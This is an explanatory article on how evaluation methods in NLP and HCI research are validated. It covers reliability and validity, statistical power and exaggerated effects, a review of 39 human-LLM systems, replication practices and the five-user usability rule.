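# How evaluation methods in AI research are validated, and what small participant samples do to the results

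## What it means to test an evaluation method

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to translate, summarise and converse. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers. Researchers in both fields need to find out how well their systems work. Some watch people use a system and question them afterwards. Others pay raters to score its output, or compute an automatic metric such as the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. In recent years many have used a large language model as an "LLM judge" to score the output. These procedures are all evaluation methods, and a published claim that one system is better than another usually relies on one or two of them.

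An evaluation method can itself be faulty, and finding that out takes a different kind of study. Suppose a team asks twenty people to rate two chat assistants, A and B, for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and B scores half a point higher. The team has evaluated the systems, but it has not learned whether the same people would give the same ratings next week, or whether an answer rated 5 helps anyone more than an answer rated 3. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for planning and documenting evaluations of systems in which people work with AI, uses the term meta-evaluation for assessing the reliability and validity of an evaluation design. Checking whether people who gave high ratings also finished more of their tasks would be a validation study.

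### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a method's results, and researchers measure it differently depending on what might make the results vary.

Raters may disagree with one another, and raw agreement is a poor measure of their consistency because two careless raters will still agree often. Say that two raters each accept 80 out of 100 answers. By chance alone they would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so an observed agreement of 76% is only 8 percentage points above chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Fleiss's kappa does the same for more than two raters.

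Results may also drift over time. A test-retest study checks for this by running the same evaluation twice and comparing the scores. The check is as necessary for machines as for people, since Ma and colleagues point out that an LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt.

Then there is internal consistency, which matters when a questionnaire has several questions about one thing. If three questions are all supposed to measure usefulness, people who score high on one should score high on the others. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form it equals k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where k is the number of questions and r their average correlation, so three questions with an average correlation of 0.5 reach 0.75. (It has nothing to do with the other alpha, the significance threshold, which comes up below.)

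### Validity

Validity is how far a method measures the property its users say it measures. Helpfulness, readability and creativity are what psychologists call constructs, properties that nobody can observe directly, so a score can only stand in for them. Construct validity is the degree to which the score captures the construct, and researchers argue for it with several kinds of evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the testing of AI agents, describes two of them. Content validity depends on whether the evaluation covers the whole construct or only the part that is easy to score. Criterion validity is how well the score correlates with an outside standard, which may be available at the same time (concurrent) or come later, such as performance after release (predictive). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, adds further checks from the social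 sciences, including whether a score correlates with other measures of the same construct. It also treats construct validity as a matter of degree and context, which seems right because a method may work for one purpose and fail for another.

A score can be misleading because it misses part of the construct it is meant to measure or because something outside the construct affects it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of the second problem, in which AI help raises a person's score through fluent or wordy text without improving the skill being tested.

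Ecological validity is the narrower question of whether a result from a controlled setting carries over to ordinary use. An hour in a laboratory on a task the researcher chose may show little about a tool that people will use at work for months while half-distracted.

*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) reports a fairly full validation of a test of how much people know about AI. Cronbach's alpha was 0.83, which is good. Scores correlated at 0.58 with an existing set of questions on the subject and at 0.42 with a follow-up quiz, which is evidence of predictive validity. Their correlation with people's ratings of their own AI literacy was close to zero, at 0.04. The paper counts this in the test's favour because it shows that the test does not measure self-image. The result is also a reason to be wary of evaluations that only ask participants how well they did.

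Readability formulas show that a measure can be highly reliable but have poor validity. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, often used to evaluate systems that simplify text, is 0.39 times the average number of words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the average number of syllables per word, minus 15.59. Its test-retest reliability is perfect because a program will always compute the same score for the same text. But shuffling the words within every sentence would make the text unreadable without changing the score. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) therefore advises caution with such formulas.

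The failure is less complete on real texts. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared readability metrics with human judgments on five data sets, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For two formulas of the Flesch family, the correlations ranged in size from 0.15 to 0.58, depending on the data set. The scores therefore bear some relation to human judgments, but its strength depends on the texts and can't be determined from the scores alone. Checking it requires human judgments, which are scarce. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which tested eight formulas commonly used for plain-language summaries, identified only one suitable data set of human ratings.

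### What a sample counts

An evaluation with "a sample of 600" may involve only three people. If three raters each score two systems' answers to the same 100 questions, they produce 600 ratings. The study still has only three raters and 100 questions, and it has no participants in the sense of people who used a system for their own purposes.

Each of these numbers limits a different conclusion. The number of participants bears on whether other users would have the same experience, the number of raters on whether other judges would give the same scores, and the number of items on whether the result would hold for other questions. Having more of one does not make up for having too few of another. If one of the three raters favors long answers, adding a thousand questions will not remove that bias. An analysis that treats the 600 ratings as 600 independent opinions will therefore greatly overstate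 the certainty of the result, because only three people gave the ratings.

The number of systems matters most in meta-evaluation. To validate an automatic metric, researchers commonly check whether it ranks systems in the same order as people do. With five translation systems, the correlation between the metric and human judgments is calculated from five points, even if each system translated ten thousand sentences.

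### Power: the same question put to 25 people and to 100

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the effect of sample size. In the example, 65% of the whole population prefers system B to system A. Researchers who do not know this ask some people to choose, then count the votes.

The standard procedure starts from a null hypothesis, here that people have no preference and each vote is like a coin toss. The researchers then calculate the p-value, which is the probability that coin tosses would give a result at least as lopsided as theirs. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed beforehand, called α and usually set at 0.05, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant. The test is two-sided if a large majority for either system would count against the null hypothesis.

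With 25 voters, coin tosses produce a split of 17 to 8 or wider about 11% of the time, and 18 to 7 or wider about 4% of the time. B therefore needs at least 18 votes, or 72%, to pass a 5% significance threshold. But if 65% of people prefer B, the most likely counts are 16 and 17, so the test will usually miss a sizable preference.

Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. An exact calculation gives the following figures.

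| | 25 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Votes B needs for significance | 18 (72%) | 61 (61%) |
| Chance of a significant result if nobody has a preference | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Power if 65% prefer B | 31% | 83% |
| Average vote for B among significant results in its favour | 76% | 66% |

By convention researchers aim for 80% power, so the larger study is adequate and the smaller one is badly short.

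Power depends on the effect size as well as the number of people. In the example, the effect size is 15 percentage points, the difference between 65% and an even split. For ratings, researchers often use a standardised measure such as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is one point, a difference of half a point is a d of 0.5. Smaller effects require more people to detect, so reaching 80% power takes about 90 people if 65% prefer B and nearly 800 if 55% do. Researchers can also calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a given study would detect with 80% power. For 25 people, it is a preference of about 77%.

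Researchers can do these calculations before they recruit anyone, but many do not. In *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices*, Vankelecom, Schacht and colleagues (2025) reviewed 903 articles in psychology, where researchers have worried about this problem for decades. The share of articles that reported a power analysis rose from 9.5% in 2015–2016 to 30% in 2020–2021.

### Exaggeration and wrong signs

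Low power makes a study more likely to miss a real effect and, less obviously, makes significant results overstate it. With 25 people, a result in B's favour is significant only if it gives B at least 72%. The true figure is 65%, so every such result is too high. On average, these results give B 76%, which is 26 points above an even split, when the real lead is 15. With 100 people the threshold is 61%, below the true figure, and significant results are about right on average.

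Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, provided the terms for this problem. A Type M (magnitude) error is a significant result that exaggerates the true effect. The exaggeration ratio is the average factor by which significant results exaggerate it, which in the example is about 1.7 with 25 voters and 1.1 with 100. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result with the wrong sign, here a significant majority for A. Type S errors are rarer, and with 25 voters fewer than one significant result in a thousand would favour A. By Gelman and Carlin's calculations, exaggeration becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%, and wrong signs only when it drops below about 10%.

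Whether a sample is small depends on the size of the effect being studied. Gelman and Carlin examined a study of 2,972 Americans which reported that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and everyone else 48%, a statistically significant difference of 8 percentage points. Most known influences on the sex ratio of births change it by a point or less. If the true difference were a full point, which they considered generous, a significant result from a study of that size would have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction and would, on average, be eight times too large.

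The effect assumed in a power calculation must come from outside the study. In the voting example, a team that gets 76% from 25 people by luck and plans its next study around that figure will conclude that about 30 people are enough. The next study will then also be too small, even though the power calculation appears to justify its size.

Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, calls the Type S error conceptually incoherent and would rather teach researchers about critical effect sizes. Gelman, in a reply on the same page, defends the regular use of both Type S and Type M errors in planning and interpreting studies. The disagreement matters little here, because critical effect sizes also reveal the exaggeration. A critical effect size is the smallest observed effect that would be statistically significant in a study. In the example it is 72%, and anyone who compares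 that number with a plausible true effect can see that a significant result would be an exaggeration.

### How many significant results are true

So far we have assumed that B really is better. In practice, researchers test many ideas, only some of which work, and readers mostly see the significant results, so we also need to know what share of those results are true.

Take 1,000 comparisons, and suppose that in 200 of them a real difference exists while in 800 there is none. The prior odds of a real effect, written R, are then 200 to 800, or 0.25. With α at 0.05, the 800 empty comparisons yield 40 significant results by luck. At 80% power the 200 real differences yield 160. That makes 200 significant results, of which 80% are true. At 30% power the real differences yield only 60, luck still contributes 40, and the share of true results falls to 60%. In general:

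share of significant results that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

Ioannidis (2005) made the formula famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. A response to that essay, *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005), gives a version that is easy to remember, in which the odds that a significant result is true equal the prior odds, R, times power divided by α. With α at 0.05, a significant result multiplies the prior odds by 16 at 80% power and by 6 at 30% power.

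The low power of small studies raises the share of significant results that are false, because true effects are less likely to reach significance. It does not raise the chance of a significant result when there is no effect, which researchers cap when they choose α. In the voting example, that chance stays below 5% at both sample sizes. It is 4.3% with 25 people and 3.5% with 100, and the two differ only because votes come in whole numbers. Both quantities are called the false-positive rate, so the common claim that small studies have a higher one is easy to misread. Vankelecom and colleagues, for instance, write that low power can yield "an increased false positive rate in published literature", which is true of the share of false findings in print but not of the error rate of any single test. They also describe how low power can raise the error rate indirectly. A researcher with a small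 study and a disappointing result may be tempted to try other analyses until one is significant, and α then no longer limits the error rate.

*Statistical Rigor and the Perils of Chance* (Button, 2016) summarises a 2013 analysis by Button and six colleagues that put the median statistical power of neuroscience studies at close to 20%. At that level, if only one hypothesis in ten is true, 31% of significant results are true, and the effects they report are inflated by about half. If half of all hypotheses are true, 80% of significant results are true.

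The spread from 31% to 80% at the same power is due to R, which nobody knows. The formula describes significant results as a class at a given power, and does not show that a particular p-value means less when it comes from a small study. The statistics blog StatsChat (2013) explained that the 2013 analysis and the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who had argued the reverse, were both right because they made different comparisons. The analysis compared small and large studies of the same effect. Wagenmakers compared small and large studies with the same p-value, where the small study must have observed the larger effect.

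For comparisons of AI systems, R may well be high, since two different systems are rarely exactly equally good. If R is 1, 86% of significant results are true even at 30% power. But a high R does not reduce exaggeration, which depends on power alone. A literature of small studies could therefore be right about which system is better nearly every time and still badly overstate the difference.

### What a larger sample cannot fix

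The errors described so far come from chance, so they shrink as samples grow. In the voting example, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points with 25 people, 9 with 100 and 3 with 1,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many people.

A larger sample does not reduce systematic error. Suppose systems A and B are meant for nurses, half of whom prefer each, but the researchers recruit computing students, 65% of whom prefer B. A study of 25 students will find a statistically significant preference for B about 31% of the time, a study of 100 students 83% of the time, and a study of 1,000 almost always. As the sample grows, the margin of error narrows around 65%, while the correct figure for nurses is 50%, so the researchers become more confident in a wrong answer. A sample of 25 nurses would give an imprecise estimate, but it would be an estimate of nurses' preferences. Ma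 and colleagues discuss this problem as one of population validity, and they observe that crowdworkers and students, whom researchers recruit because they are cheap and easy to reach, may not represent the people a system is for.

Recruitment is only one source of systematic error. Ioannidis combines all the faults of design, data, analysis and reporting that produce false findings into one term in the formula, u, the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but are reported as findings. With R at 0.25 and power at 80%, a u of 10% cuts the share of true findings from 80% to 59%, slightly more than a fall in power from 80% to 30% does on its own. Recruiting more people raises power but does not change u, and even at 100% power the share would be only 63%.

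## A review of 39 human-AI systems, and why validation is rare

Ma and colleagues filled in their template, the SPHERE evaluation card, for 39 published systems in which people work with a large language model. Of the papers describing these systems, 21 came from CHI, the main annual conference in HCI, and 18 came from NLP conferences. All appeared between January 2022 and September 2024. The review records which evaluation methods each system's researchers used and whether they checked those methods.

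### The card and the coding

The nine authors built the card by listing the aspects of evaluation that matter in their own areas and grouping them into themes. The card has five questions with 18 possible answers, and a coder marks each answer as present or absent.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What the evaluation covers | The model alone, the whole system; effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction |
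| How the researchers evaluate | Intrinsically, extrinsically; with quantitative methods, with qualitative methods |
| Who or what evaluates | Experts, intended users; fixed metrics and benchmarks, a language model |
| How long it takes | Seconds; minutes or hours; days or longer |
| How the researchers validate the evaluation | Checks of reliability, checks of validity |

In an intrinsic evaluation, researchers judge a system or its output against set criteria, such as whether a writing assistant's suggestions are grammatical. In an extrinsic evaluation, researchers look at what happens when people use the system, such as whether they write faster.

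One worked example, which is not among the 39 systems, is AngleKindling, a tool that uses press releases to suggest story ideas to journalists. Its developers asked 12 professional journalists to brainstorm with AngleKindling and with an existing tool, for 15 minutes each. The journalists rated both tools on 7-point scales and then gave interviews. On the card, this is a short extrinsic evaluation of a whole system by experts who are also the intended users. The only item listed under validation is that the developers varied the order of the tools so that practice would not favour either.

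To find the 39 papers, Ma and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for "human" or "user" together with "system" and "large language model" or "LLM". They used a language model to judge whether each paper presented and evaluated a system of the right kind, and they also inspected papers by hand. Six of them did the coding. They first coded two papers independently and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 (a measure of agreement interpreted like kappa). They then discussed their disagreements and divided up the other 37 papers, which apparently had one coder each. Because the 0.69 comes from only two papers, before any discussion, it is weak evidence of how consistent the rest of the coding was.

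### What the papers reported

Only five of the 39 papers had more than 30 participants. Researchers who checked the reliability of their evaluation methods almost always measured agreement between raters. One paper reported Cronbach's alpha. None used a test-retest check or the split-half method, in which researchers divide a questionnaire into two halves and correlate the scores.

A study can also report agreement between raters that turns out to be low. About 60 teaching experts judged replies from LearnLM-Tutor, an AI tutor that serves as the second worked example, with at least three experts judging each reply. Their agreement across the nine items on the scoring sheet was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.3. The developers took the majority vote for each reply, which left the disagreement out of everything they calculated afterwards.

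On validity, the papers mentioned randomised designs, counterbalancing (varying the order of conditions, as the AngleKindling developers did) and questionnaires that other researchers had already validated, such as the System Usability Scale. The count of papers with some check of validity includes all of these, which makes it generous. By the definition in the previous section, randomising and counterbalancing are not validation. They protect a comparison from particular biases, but a study that uses them may still rely on a helpfulness rating that has little to do with how much the system helps. An established questionnaire is better evidence, but the earlier researchers tested it on other systems and other people.

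In another respect, the review may be too strict. The coders recorded a check only where a paper mentioned it explicitly, so a team that tested its questionnaire but lacked the space to say so would count as not having tested it. Teams may therefore validate their methods somewhat more often than they report.

Twenty of the 21 HCI papers included an extrinsic evaluation, compared with 10 of the 18 NLP papers, but most of these 30 were controlled comparisons on a task the researchers had chosen. Only two teams studied a system in real deployment. One had participants use ContextCam in their daily lives for three days, and the other opened a dialogue system to the public for more than six months. Three of the 13 NLP papers with user evaluations recruited experts in the relevant domain.

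Of the 25 papers with a quantitative extrinsic evaluation, eight reported only users' own ratings. This is probably the most worrying number in the review, because in the AI literacy study described earlier, people's ratings of their own knowledge had almost no correlation with their test scores. Self-ratings may be more accurate for other constructs (people presumably know whether they enjoyed using something), but researchers can't check this if they collect only ratings.

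### What a participant count can show

Ma and colleagues write that small numbers of users can limit generalisability, introduce bias and leave statistical tests with too little power. Low power is plausible for many of these papers, but the count does not establish it.

Five of the 18 NLP papers fall below 30 participants because their authors used other methods instead of a user evaluation.

A study's design can affect its power more than the number of participants does. Suppose 30 people rate two systems, and the researchers compare the average ratings at the usual 5% threshold. If each person tries only one system, so that 15 people rate each, the smallest difference the study can detect with 80% power is about 1.06 standard deviations, which is very large. If all 30 people try both systems and their two ratings correlate at 0.5, that difference falls to about 0.53. With a correlation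 of 0.8, it falls to about a third of a standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 people who try both systems can detect a difference of about 0.89, so their study is slightly more sensitive than one in which 30 people try one system each. Twelve people are enough only if the systems could plausibly differ by that much. To estimate the power of the 39 studies, someone would have to choose a defensible effect size for each, as Card and colleagues did for experiments in NLP.

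Statistical power only applies to studies that use a statistical test. Many of the HCI papers relied partly on interviews to find out what kinds of trouble users have and why. Twelve interviews may be enough for that, and Ma and colleagues note that generalisability may not be a priority in qualitative work. The problem arises when researchers recruit only enough people for interviews but also run a significance test on those people's ratings.

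Readers also can't tell from the number of participants whether a sample is biased, because bias depends on who the participants are, as in the earlier example where students stood in for nurses.

The corpus is a small sample too. If the 39 papers were a random draw from a larger literature, five out of 39 would be compatible with a true share between about 6% and 27%, and finding no test-retest check would be compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. The literature is certainly larger. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers from CHI alone that engaged with language models between 2020 and 2024, though its criterion was broader, since a paper could qualify without presenting a system. Large studies and repeated measurements would be uncommon even at the top of those ranges, so sampling error is unlikely to change the main findings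 of the SPHERE review.

There is much less evidence that the card improves evaluations. Ma and colleagues asked two authors from their sample how they would improve their own studies, had them fill in a card, and asked again. The second time, both proposed studying their system in use over a longer period. Two doctoral students, one from each field, wrote plans for reproducing an evaluation from the other field and revised them after seeing the card. The revised plans were more detailed and accurate. But people often improve a plan when they return to it, and no participant made a second attempt without the card. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the card needs fuller testing and warn that researchers might fill it in as a formality.

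### How seldom researchers repeat a study

Much of the evidence on why checking is rare concerns replication, in which researchers repeat a study to see whether its finding holds. Repeating a study tests a method's reliability much more than its validity, so replication only partly overlaps with validation. But HCI researchers have counted replications, which are easier to count than validation studies.

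In *Is Once Enough?*, Hornbæk, Sander and colleagues (2014) reviewed 891 papers from CHI and three journals, published between 2008 and 2010. They found 28 replications, or 3%. Among the 429 papers that reported a quantitative experiment on people using an interface, the share was 6.5%. Only three of the 28 followed the original study as closely as possible. About half confirmed the earlier finding, three did not, seven had mixed results, and the coders could not classify the other four.

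Most replication papers compared their results with the original in general terms, such as "consistent with", and only two compared effect sizes. General terms can hide large differences. One replication of work on how people read graphs reported a significant effect of plot density, as the original study had. Hornbæk and colleagues estimated the new effect at a d of 0.13, against 0.79 or 1.58 in the original. These estimates are rough, but the effect may have shrunk to a sixth of its former size, which "consistent" describes poorly. The drop could be due to an exaggerated original result or to the move from a laboratory to online crowdworkers.

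Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026) made a more recent count in *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, which covers research on whether people can use security and privacy tools. They searched 13 conferences and workshops from 2016 to 2025 and found 24 replicated user studies, none of them replicated exactly. Fourteen of the replications changed both the procedure and the setting or participants, although the coders counted even a switch from a 5-point to a 7-point scale as a change of procedure.

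Such totals depend on how the reviewers search. Mack and colleagues looked for words such as "replicate" and "repeat" in titles and abstracts, whereas Hornbæk and colleagues read the papers and found 11 replications that never used any form of the word "replication". Schmüser and colleagues, who covered the same field in 2026, found only 14 replications, apparently because they searched more narrowly. The true numbers are therefore probably higher than the published ones, though not by enough to make replication common.

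Reproduction is a more modest test, in which researchers rerun the original analysis on the original data. In *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction*, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2026) tried this for every CHI paper with shared study data and analysis code, and could fully reproduce 49% of them. Sharing was voluntary, so the rest of the literature may well be less reproducible.

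### Cost and precedent

The best direct evidence on how practitioners choose their evaluation methods concerns natural language generation (NLG), the part of NLP that produces text. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people from 12 organisations and then surveyed 61. They recruited through their own contacts and social media, and most respondents were researchers working on English. With 61 answers, the margin of error on each percentage is up to about 13 points, before counting any recruitment bias. Participants answered questions about evaluation in general and did not have to explain why a particular method had gone unvalidated, so any explanation for the lack of validation is partly an inference.

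When respondents ranked the resources that most limited their evaluations, 50% put expert annotators in their top three, 42% the ability to deploy a system, and 37% the cost of crowdsourcing. People who can barely afford one round of ratings probably will not pay for a second round to test the first.

But cost explains the lack of large validation studies much better than the lack of small checks, some of which are almost free. Cronbach's alpha requires no new data if a questionnaire already has several questions about one construct, and rerunning an LLM judge on the same outputs is usually cheap. Hornbæk and colleagues describe experiments that included both interfaces from an earlier study, but whose researchers didn't make the one extra comparison that would have checked the earlier difference. Even a retest may cost little. The AngleKindling participants received $30 each, so a second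 session for all 12 would have cost $360. It would be harder to get busy journalists to come back, and to find new press releases of equal difficulty so that memory of the first session doesn't affect the second.

Precedent is the best-documented influence on what people do instead. In the survey, 55% of respondents placed existing standards and practices among the top three considerations that guided their evaluations, while 29% placed performance in deployment there. 57% said they always or often used automatic metrics developed for a different task, and 43% thought such metrics could be reliable for the new task. Publication is an obvious motive, since 77% said one purpose of their evaluation was to report results in a paper, and a familiar metric allows comparison with earlier papers even if nobody has tested it for the task. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this discourages unfamiliar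 measures, an interpretation that fits the answers well.

Following precedent can also keep researchers from discovering that a metric is bad. Among respondents who used crowdworkers, 47% said they always or often did so only after a system had scored well on automatic metrics. The crowdworkers then see few outputs that the metric rated poorly. If some of those outputs were good, researchers don't find out, and they continue to trust the metric.

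### No agreed standard to validate against

Testing criterion validity requires something to compare the method with. In NLG this is usually human judgment, and 69% of the survey respondents thought that automatic metrics should always or often be assessed by their correlation with it. But "human evaluation" covers very different methods. Of the respondents, 56% considered crowdsourcing reliable, 71% inspection by the practitioners themselves, and 89% measures of how people use a deployed system. The trust in practitioners' own inspection is odd, because only 38% of those who regularly read through outputs said they always or often followed a formal method.

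People also disagree about what they are judging. One interviewee said that linguists regard fluency and grammaticality as clearly distinct, while most people in NLP do not know the difference. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of problems in evaluating generated text, describes an analysis of summaries in which raters' scores for language quality barely correlated with their scores for how much of the source the summary covered. No single metric could agree closely with both, so anyone validating a metric must first decide which property it should measure.

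This difficulty resembles what the sociologist Harry Collins called the "experimenter's regress", an idea that *Is replication important for HCI?* (Greiffenhagen and Reeves, 2013) applies to HCI. Scientists trust a finding because a good instrument produced it, and they trust the instrument because it produces correct findings. When the correct finding is itself in dispute, as it was for gravitational waves in the 1970s, a failed replication may mean that the original was wrong or that the new instrument is faulty. A low correlation between a new metric and human ratings is similarly ambiguous, since either the metric or the ratings may be at fault.

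Researchers lack an agreed standard for validating their methods. This may deter them from trying, but that is conjecture, and it wouldn't explain a failure to check reliability, which requires no outside standard. For example, researchers can ask the same people the same question two weeks later without a theory of what helpfulness is. None of the 39 teams reported doing this.

### Unavailable data

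Researchers who want to test someone else's method often cannot get the materials they need from earlier studies. *Embracing Transparency* (Chakravorti, Gautam and Rajtmajer, 2024) cites a count in which 7% of papers at CHI 2022 shared raw data and 17% shared processed data. In the same count, however, the share of papers that published their interview questions rose from 2% in 2017 to 25% in 2022. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues compared CHI papers from those two years and found improvement on 10 of 17 transparency criteria.

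*Transparency of CHI Research Artifacts* surveyed authors from CHI 2018 and 2019, and 34% responded. Their reasons for not sharing included misunderstandings about the purpose of sharing and about where data can be hosted reliably. Chakravorti and colleagues interviewed 18 early-career researchers, most of them doctoral students, who added lack of time, training and incentives, worries about intellectual property, and the privacy of participants. Several of them thought that open science did not apply to qualitative research.

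Some evidence from researchers who have done replications suggests that availability makes a difference. Mack and colleagues surveyed 25 replication authors about their motives. The most common theme was confirming or generalising a result, with 26 coded mentions. Ready-made materials and saved effort had 19, as did wanting to see whether a finding still held after changes in technology and attitudes. All the respondents had completed a replication, so their answers are not evidence of what stops other researchers from doing one.

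For automatic metrics, Gehrmann and colleagues describe a circular dependency. Developers of better metrics need system outputs and many human judgments of those outputs, which are hard to get. The builders of text-generation systems are best placed to supply both, but they will produce suitable data only if they already evaluate their systems carefully. This explains why a metric may go untested for years, but not why a team leaves its own questionnaire untested, since that team has all the data.

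### Rewards for novelty

Many researchers blame the publication system. In *RepliCHI*, a 2011 proposal for a panel at CHI, Wilson and Mackay wrote that the conference rewards novelty and often accepts significant results from a single study of 20 users as true. Gehrmann and colleagues see an "incentive mismatch" between evaluating well and publishing new models. *You Can't Publish Replication Studies (and How to Anyways)* (2019) attributes the small number of published replications to reluctant reviewers and venues.

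There is less evidence than the number of such statements suggests. The 2019 paper supports its claim with three references, which are to Hornbæk and colleagues, an earlier essay by Greenberg and Buxton, and the organisers of a workshop that grew out of the RepliCHI panel. Hornbæk and colleagues counted replications but did not measure reviewers' attitudes, for which they cite the same essay by Greenberg and Buxton. A widely shared suspicion can look like an established result when each paper cites the one before. Counts of published papers cannot separate replications that reviewers rejected from those that nobody wrote. A direct test would compare how reviewers treat replications and new studies of equal quality.

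All four outlets that Hornbæk and colleagues studied asked for originality in their instructions to authors. CHI's instructions for 2014 called an original contribution "not just helpful but essential". Authors seem to have framed their papers to match. Hornbæk and colleagues point to a paper on the effects of distance from a computer voice while driving, whose authors presented it as the first test of its kind in a car, although it could equally well have been described as a replication of an earlier experiment. They also contacted the researchers behind the 28 replications. Of the 23 who replied, 13 said they had not planned their study as a replication.

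Conferences may get more replications if they mention them in their calls for papers. SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security, has given replications their own paragraph in its call since 2017, and it published 11 of the 24 that Mack and colleagues found. CHI published six, and its subcommittee for privacy and security did not mention replications in its call. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because nine of the 24 papers had an author from the University of Bonn, so one group's enthusiasm explains a good part of the total. Eleven papers in ten years is also still not many. CHI has tried other ways to encourage replication. The 2011 panel led to a workshop, whose proceedings, *RepliCHI 2013* (2013), include reports that replicating researchers presented together with the original authors. Some later CHI conferences had a category for "validation and refutation", according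 to *RepliCHI*, a glossary entry from Statistics for HCI.

### Whether the checking is worth doing

All these explanations assume that researchers should check more than they do, and some people in HCI disagree. Greiffenhagen and Reeves argue that the natural sciences, which advocates of replication hold up as a model, leave a vast number of results unreplicated. Scientists there repeat an experiment when they have a specific reason, usually that someone disputes the result. If so, a replication rate of 3% could reflect sensible judgments about where to spend effort. One of the replication authors in the 2026 survey was harsher, saying that most user studies are not worth repeating because they are so noisy that everyone expects the results to differ. Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025), in *Context is Key for Reproducibility of Empirical Studies in Human-Computer Interaction*, add that general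 frameworks for reproducibility may miss the particular users, devices and surroundings with which HCI researchers evaluate prototypes.

The argument for checking only disputed results is reasonable for single findings, many of which nobody will build on, but much weaker for evaluation methods. A wrong finding about one menu design mostly affects people interested in that menu, while a faulty questionnaire or metric can distort every comparison that uses it. Its scores will look ordinary, so nobody has a particular reason to dispute them.

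## The five-user rule and the comparison of usability methods

In a usability test, an observer watches people carry out tasks with an interface and records where they run into trouble. Around 1990, HCI researchers began to examine closely how many users a test needs and whether experts could find the same problems more cheaply by inspecting the interface. The work on sample size produced the field's best-known rule of thumb, that five users are enough. Comparing the methods led to a dispute over whether the comparisons had measured usability at all.

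### Where the number five comes from

Developers rarely used the usability methods that specialists recommended. To remedy this, Nielsen's *Guerrilla HCI* proposed "discount" methods that required few users, little preparation and only simple analysis. Some evidence suggested that a few users might be enough. Robert Virzi tested an electronic calendar with 20 students, who revealed 40 problems, and a voicemail system with 12 people, who revealed 13. When he drew random subsets of these participants, four or five people revealed on average about 80% of the problems found by the whole group, as Fox (2015) recounts.

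A short derivation accounts for the pattern. Let p be the probability that one user runs into a particular problem and the observer notices. That user misses the problem with probability 1 − p, and n independent users all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is the same for every problem, the expected share of problems that n users reveal is:

share found = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this curve to five user tests and six heuristic evaluations, in which evaluators inspect an interface against a short list of design principles. The average p was 0.31, so five users would find 84% of the problems and a sixth would add only 5 percentage points.

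The value of p varied widely around the average. In the user test of an office suite, p was 0.12, so five users would find 47% of the problems. When people with expertise in both usability and telephone systems inspected a banking service, p was 0.58, so five of them would find 99%. At a p of 0.10, five would find 41%.

Nielsen and Landauer calculated that in a single test of a medium-large project, it pays to keep adding users up to the fifteenth rather than stop at five. They assumed that a test costs $3,000 plus $1,000 per user and that each problem found is worth $15,000. The ratio of benefits to costs is highest at 3.2 users, or at 6.7 if each new version of the design costs another $20,000. They defended their earlier advice of "about five" by arguing that budgets are often tight and that a team would fix the first problems and test again.

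### When the formula fails

The formula requires that all problems be equally easy to detect. In practice, some problems affect nearly every user and others appear only in unusual circumstances. The table shows the result when half of the problems have a p of 0.52 and the other half a p of 0.10, which keeps the average at 0.31.

| | 5 users | 10 users | 15 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.31 for every problem | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
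| p = 0.52 for half, 0.10 for half | 69% | 83% | 90% |
| p = 0.10 for every problem | 41% | 65% | 79% |

Any variation in how easy usability problems are to find lowers the share of them that a group of two or more users finds, because running into an obvious problem for the fifth time reveals nothing new.

To calculate the share of problems found, researchers also need to know the total number of problems. They often use the number found so far, which makes their estimate of p too high. Suppose an interface has 100 problems, each with a p of 0.10. Five users will reveal about 41 of them, in about 50 encounters. Researchers who take 41 as the total will estimate p at 50 / (5 × 41), or 0.24, and conclude from the formula that the test has found 75% of the problems.

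Nielsen and Landauer avoided this by estimating the total from the shape of the curve. If one user reveals 10 problems on average and two reveal 17, then p is 2 − 17/10, or 0.3, and the total is 10/0.3, about 33. These estimates are rough when few users have been tested. Their standard deviation was 21% of the number of problems observed in the full study with four users, and 11% with five. Even the full studies sometimes missed problems. In the office suite test, 76 of the 145 problems were each found with only one of the 15 users.

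Users must also be independent of one another. Five colleagues with the same training will probably run into the same problems, so together they will reveal fewer than five strangers would. A different kind of dependence arises when certain problems tend to affect the same users. The average share of problems found stays the same, but some groups of five find far more than others.

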